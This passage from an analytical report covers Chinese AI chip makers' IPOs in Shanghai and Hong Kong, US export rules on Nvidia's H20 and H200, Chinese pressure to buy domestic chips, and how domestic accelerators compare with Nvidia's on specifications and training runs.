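Under the rules, the exchange and the CSRC have three months in total, and the company has up to three more to answer questions, but many mainland applicants have waited a year or longer. Moore Threads needed four months from acceptance to registration. Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* describes three to six months as an accelerated pace, citing CXMT and the robot maker Unitree. Cambricon had moved faster than Moore Threads in 2020, so priority for an AI chip designer was not new. Enflame took longest of the four, although Global Times' *China's GPU unicorn Enflame Technology gains STAR Market IPO approval* (2026) presents its approval as another sign of state backing for technology companies.

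### The Hong Kong route

Hong Kong's exchange ordinarily accepts a company without profits if it has annual revenue of at least HK$500 million and a market value of at least HK$4 billion. Chapter 18C of its listing rules, in force since March 2023, requires less revenue from "specialist technology" companies, in fields such as AI and advanced hardware. They need revenue of HK$250 million if they are worth at least HK$4 billion. A company with less revenue, or none, can apply if it is worth at least HK$8 billion. The exchange originally set the two Chapter 18C valuations at HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion, then lowered them in September 2024 for three years.

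Biren's 2024 revenue of about 337 million yuan, or roughly HK$365 million, met the threshold for Chapter 18C but not for the ordinary route. Iluvatar CoreX, with revenue of about 540 million yuan, met both thresholds.

Chapter 18C also relies on professional investors to vouch for a company. At least two experienced outside investors must have invested substantial sums at least a year before the application. At the IPO, at least half the shares must go to independent institutions that help set the price.

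Since May 2025, specialist technology companies have been able to apply confidentially and publish their prospectus only after a hearing by the exchange's listing committee. This keeps information about their customers, suppliers and finances from competitors for longer, and rivals learn nothing if the company withdraws its application. Alibaba's chip unit applied confidentially on 11 September 2026, and Alibaba disclosed the application two months later, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong*.

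A mainland company also needs clearance from Beijing. Under rules from 2023, it must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying abroad. The CSRC can consult other ministries and stop a listing it considers a threat to national security. This filing is in effect an approval, because the Hong Kong exchange won't hold a hearing on the application without the CSRC's notice.

In 2026 the CSRC became stricter about "red chips", companies that run a mainland business through a holding company registered abroad. Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that closer scrutiny of foreign capital forced more of them to unwind these structures. But in June Momenta, a self-driving company with a Cayman Islands parent, became the first company with such a structure to get clearance in more than four months, according to *Momenta granted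 regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (2026). Biren and Iluvatar CoreX had avoided the problem by listing shares of their mainland companies directly.

### Why Shanghai's offer prices are low

In a large Shanghai IPO, each institution states a price and the number of shares it wants. The underwriter discards the highest bids, up to 3% of the total volume. It then calculates the median and the weighted average of the remaining bids, once for all institutions and once for long-term investors such as mutual funds and pension funds. The offer price rarely exceeds the lowest of these four figures.

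An institution gets no shares if it bids below the final price or if the underwriter discards its bid as too high. All successful bidders pay the same price. The best strategy is therefore to guess what the others will bid and bid close to that. A fund willing to pay 400 yuan for a share has no reason to bid that much if it expects the rest to bid around 115.

The companies' fundraising targets also seem to hold IPO prices down. Moore Threads raised the 8 billion yuan it had planned, MetaX matched its target after costs, and Enflame exceeded its own by only 2%. These close matches suggest that the companies and their underwriters set share prices to raise the sum they had told regulators they needed. Chinese regulators have long disliked IPOs that raise much more than planned, because companies often leave the surplus in the bank.

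Once trading starts, the price can catch up, with no daily limit for the first five days. During those days, the exchange still halts trading for ten minutes when a share first moves 30% from that day's opening price, and again at 60%. These halts could not limit the biggest jump in Moore Threads' shares, because it happened in the auction that set the opening price.

The 20% limit that follows is measured from the previous day's close, and Moore Threads fell by the full amount when its main offline lock-up ended. Once a share has fallen to the limit, trading continues only while someone will buy at that price, and the remaining sellers must wait until the next day. The rule spreads a fall over several days but doesn't prevent it. Five such days in a row would cut a share's price by two-thirds. Hong Kong has no daily price limits.

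### The tighter reviews of 2026

The mainland exchanges accepted 242 IPO applications in the first half of 2026 and only six between July and early November, according to Yicai Global. The drop is partly seasonal, because companies hurry to apply by 30 June, before their accounts for the previous year go out of date. Moore Threads and MetaX had their applications accepted on that day in 2025. The rise in terminations is harder to explain this way. The authorities ended the review or registration of 43 companies in those four months, many of them in semiconductors, at about twice the monthly rate of the first half.

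Almost all companies that reached a listing committee still passed, 99 of 103 in the first half and 39 of 40 in the second. Most of the tightening therefore happened before that stage.

In late August, several investment bankers denied that IPO scrutiny of unprofitable companies had tightened. They told Yicai Global that earlier successes had attracted weaker applicants, so more were bound to fail (*Investment Bankers Deny Rumors of Tighter IPO Scrutiny for Unprofitable Firms*). Bankers earn fees from IPOs and have reason to be reassuring, but their explanation fits some of the evidence. Sixty-four unprofitable companies had listed on the STAR Market by then, and Shenzhen's ChiNext board had also gained permission in April to accept such applicants.

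Unitree's shares had fallen by about 45% after a volatile debut when The Information reported on 9 September that the CSRC had privately told some banks and companies it was tightening listing requirements for makers of humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026) lists the new conditions as recurring revenue and either shrinking losses or real innovation. Enflame began trading two days after The Information's report.

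The CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, then lost 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than ten years. The Financial Times reported that the CSRC had informally told banks to postpone new IPOs until shares recovered. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, had planned to start allotting shares to strategic investors around the end of October for a 33 billion yuan IPO. It postponed this, and the listing could slip into the first half of 2027, according to *中 최대 낸드 업체 YMTC, 6.8조원 상장 계획 보류* (박, 2026), which draws on Reuters.

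Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, instead points to the applicants. Some applicants' results had worsened since they applied, Tian told Yicai Global, and chip companies also faced excess inventory and uncertain supplies. Both explanations can be true, but YMTC's delay came just as the market fell, and the CSRC had slowed IPOs in 2023 because of a falling market.

Some reviews continued. On 12 November Shenzhen's listing committee cleared xFusion, which makes AI servers, for an 8 billion yuan IPO. The committee had asked whether xFusion's growth would last and whether the company depended on too few customers and suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI server maker xFusion clears review for $1.5b Shenzhen IPO* (2026). Enflame had passed in June even though Tencent supplied 83.8% of its 2025 revenue, a figure from China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame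 wins IPO approval* (2026).

### Was fast approval worth the risk?

The case for fast listings is that chip designers must pay for years of research before they have much to sell, and banks are reluctant to lend to loss-making companies. Foreign money has also been harder to get since January 2025, when the United States began barring its investors from funding many private Chinese chip and AI companies. A designer that waits two years for an IPO could fall a whole generation of chips behind. Officials also argue that the growth tier protects the public. Xi Junyang, an economist at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, said in Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025) that grouping unprofitable companies together helps investors recognise the risk.

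Critics can reply that a listing passes much of this risk from venture funds to the public, and that a label does little to slow a rush for shares. While a company is still losing money, the rules bar its controlling shareholders and senior managers from selling their existing shares for three full financial years. But most other early investors can sell after one year, and they paid far less than anyone who buys on the exchange. Someone who bought Moore Threads at its first-day close had lost 31% by 7 September 2026, while investors who had received shares in the IPO were still far ahead.

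A slower review would not have prevented that loss, because reviewers check a company's disclosures and don't decide what its shares are worth once they start trading. Small investors overpaid partly because offer prices were low and new listings were scarce, and the restrictions of late 2026 make listings even scarcer. Approving more companies faster would probably serve these investors better, if the exchange kept rejecting weak ones and let offer prices rise closer to what the market will pay.

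## Why are Chinese customers buying domestic chips?

Many Chinese customers would still rather buy from Nvidia, but the US and Chinese governments both restrict sales of its chips in China. The US limits which chips Nvidia may export, and China limits how many of those its companies may import and subsidises domestic alternatives. As of early December 2026, US rules bar the export of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips to China. Nvidia has stopped shipping the older H200, which the US does license, and can't make enough of a weaker card that the rules allow.

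### How the US rules measure a chip

The main measure in the US rules is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and which became the standard chip for training large models, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

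989 × 16 = 15,824

It does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same score. Halving the length of the numbers to double a chip's speed therefore doesn't raise its score. The rules count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, and they exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

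The first BIS rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Since a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

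BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed. It also added a measure of performance density, which divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres. Otherwise customers could have bought many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and combined them. The revised limits for data-centre chips were:

| TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Rule for sales to China |
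|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the limit of 2,400. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing power switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. With the same TPP, a piece of silicon smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit.

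| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| TPP per square millimetre | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory speed per second | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes |

TPP does not measure memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which made it a poor chip for training. But memory often limits inference speed, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 could run some language models over 20% faster than the H100.

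### The H20 episode

The H20 helped Nvidia earn $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, which TPP had not covered. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

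After lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government promised in July to grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

Nvidia sold few H20s in China even after the US allowed sales again, as Chinese officials were by then discouraging purchases. It sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

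### The H200 episode

Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales to resume.

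In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls within these limits. The limits exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, including the B300, whose memory runs at 8 terabytes a second. Sellers must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. For each product, the total computing power they ship to China may not exceed half of what they sell to American customers.

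The US government collects its 25% as a tariff on H200 chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on the way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The Commerce Department seems to have wanted Nvidia's H200 sales to China to go ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve them faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

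Even so, Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports to China, including Hong Kong, had been "minimal" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China then allowed some deliveries, and AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. The company's forecast for the following quarter includes no revenue from data-centre processors there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

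It is unclear how many H200s Nvidia had sent by then. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for China to let them into the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these would count as exports to China. At $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, they would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia says it sold in the quarter. Kessler's testimony also rules out large shipments before mid-July. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips as sales to China.

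Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped. If the stockpile is close to that size, customers have little reason to order more chips until they can import the ones already in it.

### What Nvidia can still sell

Chinese buyers have turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a card for desktop workstations that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, two unnamed people told Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Total Chinese orders passed six million. Nvidia had indicated that it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

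Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a later and even lower estimate, reporting that Chinese companies expect only tens of thousands of the cards by early 2027, about 1% of their orders. Both estimates can be right, because the 1% covers only about four months. Customers who expect rationing also tend to order more than they need, so the six million cards ordered probably exceed real demand.

Huang has said that the controls reduced Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market to effectively nothing. The research firm IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Given Kessler's testimony, few of these can have been licensed H200s, so the count seems to include weaker products, chips that came through unofficial channels, or both.

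### Pressure from the Chinese government

China has announced warnings and investigations, but it has not published a general ban on Nvidia's AI chips. Reports of bans mostly come from unnamed people describing private instructions.

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antimonopoly law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment.

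The private instructions reportedly went further. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia made for China. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but Nvidia's tiny H20 sales that autumn are consistent with them.

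China has handled the H200 more flexibly. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, but should give domestic chips priority for inference. It also reported that approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. US licences would allow the ten buyers up to about a million in total, if each received the 100,000 that James mentions. James adds that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland.

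China appears to have been stricter than the US about the H200, while US law is the obstacle to buying the B300. China's policy makes sense if domestic chips are good enough for most inference but not yet for the hardest training. It gives domestic designers the easier part of the market without cutting off the country's best AI developers from foreign chips.

Reports of customs checks also rely on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent customs teams to major ports to inspect chip shipments. The teams first enforced the instructions on Nvidia's products made for China, and later also looked for smuggled chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted. According to AsiaOne, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, did not respond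 when Reuters asked about the Hong Kong stockpile in November.

### State-funded data centres and purchasing lists

Government bodies and state-owned companies have less freedom to choose than ByteDance or Tencent. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

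City governments have published softer versions of this policy. In 2024 Shanghai set a target for more than half of the chips in its new AI computing centres to be domestic by 2025. The same year, Beijing's city government published a plan to make the technology for its AI computing infrastructure fully self-reliant by 2027, with subsidies for companies that bought domestic GPUs. These documents show that officials favoured domestic chips well before the H20 dispute, but not whether the cities met their targets.

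The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that China's industry ministry had for the first time put AI chips, including products from Huawei and Cambricon, on a list of products that government buyers may choose or should prefer. The report relied on unnamed people, and the ministry had not published the list.

Since 1 January 2026, Chinese government purchasers comparing bids have treated domestically made products as 20% cheaper than they are. A domestic server offered at 1 million yuan therefore competes as if it cost 800,000. But the rule applies to the finished product, and the finance ministry has up to five years to decide how much of a product's cost must come from domestic components. Until then, a server assembled in China may benefit without containing a Chinese AI chip.

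### Subsidies, state funds and the five-year plan

Cheap electricity makes up for the higher power consumption of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres with domestic chips. Those chips reportedly used 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. At half price, that electricity would cost 65% to 75% of what an H20 operator paid at the full rate, but the discount wouldn't pay for the additional chips and buildings that slower processors require.

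Several cities have announced computing vouchers, which reduce the cost of renting computing power. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, and Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year to help companies pay for training AI models. Vouchers help domestic chip designers mainly when customers spend them at data centres that use domestic chips. A voucher spent on renting Nvidia chips supports AI development but does little for self-sufficiency.

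State funding helps chip companies survive and expand, but it doesn't directly make customers choose their products. The third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, has capital of 344 billion yuan, according to company registration records. It helped set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan and bought shares in MetaX's IPO.

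The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. They set no target for the share of AI chips that must be domestic. Their main effect is to make clear to ministries, cities and state companies that they should favour domestic technology, even without a direct order.

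### The buyers' own reasons

The most immediate reason to buy domestic chips is that Nvidia's are so hard to get. A company that needs a data centre running in six months can't rely on chips in a Hong Kong warehouse or a 5% chance of receiving its order. Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime, is quoted in Zhang's article for the state-run Global Times as saying that domestic chips now compete on performance for the price, delivery and the efficiency of whole systems. Delivery may matter most while the shortage lasts.

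Shortage has also made Nvidia's chips expensive. By late October 2026 sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. A domestic chip with a third of the H200's useful speed would then be the cheaper choice at anything below 250,000 yuan. A year earlier, it would have had to cost less than about 83,000. (This leaves out electricity, space and software, which all count against the slower chip.)

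The asking price may overstate what well-placed buyers pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university purchase on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That price covers only the cards, not a complete server, but even at that price the domestic chip would break even at about 146,000 yuan.

Chinese customers also buy domestic chips because they fear losing access to American ones. In four years the United States has twice restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US rules. A large AI customer needs years of spare parts and matching chips for expansion, and each change in the rules has made it harder to count on Nvidia for these. The rules could change again. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November 2026 that agreement was growing in Congress on restricting chip exports to China, according to China Money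 Network.

Some buyers also risk tighter restrictions because of who owns them. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended this "affiliates rule" in November 2025, after Trump's meeting with Xi. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If BIS lets the rule return, subsidiaries that can now apply to buy American chips like any other Chinese customer could face the much stricter rules for listed companies.

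Early buyers can also influence what chip designers make. Chinese model developers and chip companies increasingly adapt their software and hardware to each other, according to a report by the brokerage Orient Securities, summarised in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. This work makes domestic chips more useful to the companies that do it and a return to Nvidia less attractive.

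### Why many buyers still prefer Nvidia

Orders for the RTX PRO 5500 are the clearest sign that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. Three of China's largest AI companies were ready to spend $35 billion on this workstation card, even though two of them, Alibaba and Tencent, have stakes in chip designers.

Nvidia's H200 is attractive for training because of its performance and software. Chinese alternatives have yet to match some of its capabilities, AsiaOne reports. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that after repeated technical failures the company used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

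Switching costs money even when the new chip is fast enough. Zhang notes that each domestic designer has its own tools, so a company that buys from several may have to adapt its models, and the software that divides work among chips, for each supplier. Nvidia's customers can usually move to its next generation of chips with far less work.

Companies that want the performance of Nvidia's chips can rent them abroad instead of importing them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. At Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers used advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

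Others buy chips that smugglers have brought into China. Huang conceded at the hearing that this had probably happened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). Servers containing Blackwell chips are on offer in China for more than 20 million yuan each because of the risk and scarcity.

Renting computing power is becoming harder. Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threshold is roughly equal to 760 H100s, too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

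Leading Chinese developers have responded by indicating that they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to the Orient Securities report. The brokerage calls this a turning point, saying the developers now actively want domestic chips. But they announced the change just as they were losing access to Nvidia's chips abroad, which suggests they are switching out of necessity. Orient Securities itself describes training advanced models on domestic chips as a major challenge.

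## How do the chips compare with Nvidia's?

The Chinese AI chips on sale in late 2026 do about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H200 and about a fifth as much as its B300. Several companies and research groups have trained large models on them and report using about the same percentage of peak speed as Nvidia's customers do. Moving software to the chips is often harder than their makers suggest.

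### Arithmetic, memory, links and software

A chip's advertised speed depends on the length of the numbers it works with. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits. Finished models increasingly run at 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers can speed up the arithmetic and let more parameters fit in memory, but they are less precise, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Newer formats such as MXFP4 reduce this loss of precision by using a separate scaling factor for each small block of numbers.

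Chipmakers like to quote speeds in the shortest number format. Huawei says its Atlas 350 card does 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The comparison can't be like for like, because the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. Storing them takes at least 35 of Moore Threads' 80-gigabyte S5000 cards, but only ten of Nvidia's B300s. Memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can read stored data, matters most when a model generates text.

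Chips that share a model must exchange results at every layer, and slow links leave them idle. Software determines how much of the hardware's speed a program can use. Links and software can matter more than anything on a chip's specification sheet. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比*, an outside benchmark, compares Nvidia's GB300 with AMD's MI355X. Both have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. When each user received 47 tokens a second, the Nvidia system handled 10,332 tokens a second per GPU and the AMD system 1,389. Nvidia links 72 GPUs at full speed in one rack, while AMD's servers link eight.

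### The specifications

The figures below come from the makers, either directly or through press reports, and none comes from an outside test. A dash marks a missing figure. Arithmetic speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
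| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin (announced January 2026) | About 4,000 | About 17,500 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | – | 1,000 | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 784 GB/s |
| MetaX C600 | – | – | 144 GB | – | – |
| Enflame L600 | – | – | 144 GB | 3.6 TB/s | – |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 345 | – | – | – | – |
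| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | 600 | – | 144 GB | – | 800 GB/s |
| T-Head Zhenwu V900 (due early 2027) | – | – | 216 GB | – | 1,200 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned for late 2026) | – | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

Huawei's figures come from its roadmap, and its first product with the 950PR, the Atlas 350, fell short of them. The roadmap listed 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, but the Atlas 350 performs 1.56 quadrillion. It has 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, and TrendForce gives its bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes a second. Buyers might reasonably expect the 950DT to fall short by a similar margin. Huawei's roadmap scheduled that chip for the last quarter of 2026, but WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that it would reach Huawei's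 cloud service earlier.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China and said it had three times the performance of the M890, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Even a theoretical arithmetic speed for it remains elusive, as Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, points out. Wccftech gives the M890's 16-bit speed as 600 trillion operations a second, so tripling it would give 1,800, between the H200 and the B300. (Wccftech calls the M890 comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times as fast as the H20. By its own figure, the chip is nearly twice as fast as the A100 and four times as fast as the H20.)

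Figures for the previous generation are consistent with that estimate. Alibaba said the M890 was three times as fast as its predecessor, the Zhenwu 810E, which would put the 810E at about 200 trillion. Caixin Global (2026) placed the 810E between the H20, at 148 trillion, and the A800, at 312 trillion. Alibaba's earlier "three times" claim therefore seems to have referred to 16-bit arithmetic, and the new one may as well. The V900 won't be on sale until the first quarter of 2027, according to 赵's *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (2026).

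Moore Threads presented the S5000's successor, Huashan, in December 2025. It has two processor dies and room for eight memory stacks, and the company's charts put its arithmetic speed close to the Nvidia B200's, according to Wccftech. TrendForce's *China’s Moore Threads Unveils Huashan AI Chip* describes it as a challenger to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and says mass production was due in 2026. Notebookcheck's *China’s Moore Threads unveils Huagang GPU architecture* says the launch gave few technical details, so it is hard to say which description is right. In August 2026 Global Times was still calling the S5000 the company's flagship.

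Biren's BR166 joins two of the company's older BR106 processors in one package. Biren says it is twice as fast as a BR106, but that doesn't show how it compares with Nvidia's H200.

Nvidia's lead is likely to grow. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028.

### How fast can a chip write?

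Because a chip must read the parameters again for every token, its memory bandwidth caps how fast it can write for one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on one Atlas 350 or one H200. If every token uses all the parameters, the caps are:

- Atlas 350: 1,400 ÷ 70 = 20 tokens per second
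- H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 = 69 tokens per second

Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so the Atlas 350 could run a chatbot with this model. That speed would be frustratingly slow for a programming agent that writes thousands of tokens before anyone sees the result. The 950DT, with its faster memory, would reach up to 57 tokens a second, the same as the H20, and the B300 would reach up to 114. Storing the parameters in 4 bits each would double all these limits.

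A server that handles many users at once can produce far more tokens in total. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at its full 8-bit speed the H200 could do the arithmetic for 14,100 tokens a second. It would need about 200 simultaneous users to reach that rate. In practice it would need more, or might never reach it, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation.

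During prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt, the chip can process thousands of tokens together, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, with cheaper and slower memory, and the 950DT for training and for decoding, the stage when the model writes its answer.

Moore Threads also separated the two stages in a test with the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow. The test used 48 S5000s in six servers, with two servers for prefill and four for decoding. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* reports that each GPU read at least 4,000 prompt tokens a second in prefill or wrote at least 1,000 tokens a second in decoding. The average wait for each token was at most a tenth of a second, so a GPU writing 1,000 tokens a second could serve about 100 users at ten tokens a second each.

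Moore Threads claims that the S5000 processes long prompts 2.5 times as fast as "leading international flagship products". It doesn't name those products, but the specifications in its footnotes match Nvidia's H100, H20 and A100. The comparison is probably with the H20. Processing prompts depends on arithmetic speed, and the S5000 has 3.4 times the H20's 8-bit speed but only half the H100's, so it could hardly beat an H100 by that margin.

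### Training runs on Chinese chips

Engineers measure the efficiency of a training run by its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could do in the same time at peak speed. MFU falls when chips wait for data, wait for other chips or repeat work.

Huawei trained *Pangu Ultra* (2025) on its own Ascend chips, and China Telecom used Ascend for the models in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). Baidu trained *Qianfan-VL* (2025), a family of image-and-text models, on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. Researchers outside the chip companies used MetaX chips for *SpikingBrain* (2025) and Moore Threads chips for *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a model for robots. Zhai, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, used the largest cluster of the group in *BaGuaLu-2* (2026). They don't name their supplier, but the chip's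 64 gigabytes of memory and 480 trillion 16-bit operations a second match no Nvidia data-centre GPU, so it is probably Chinese.

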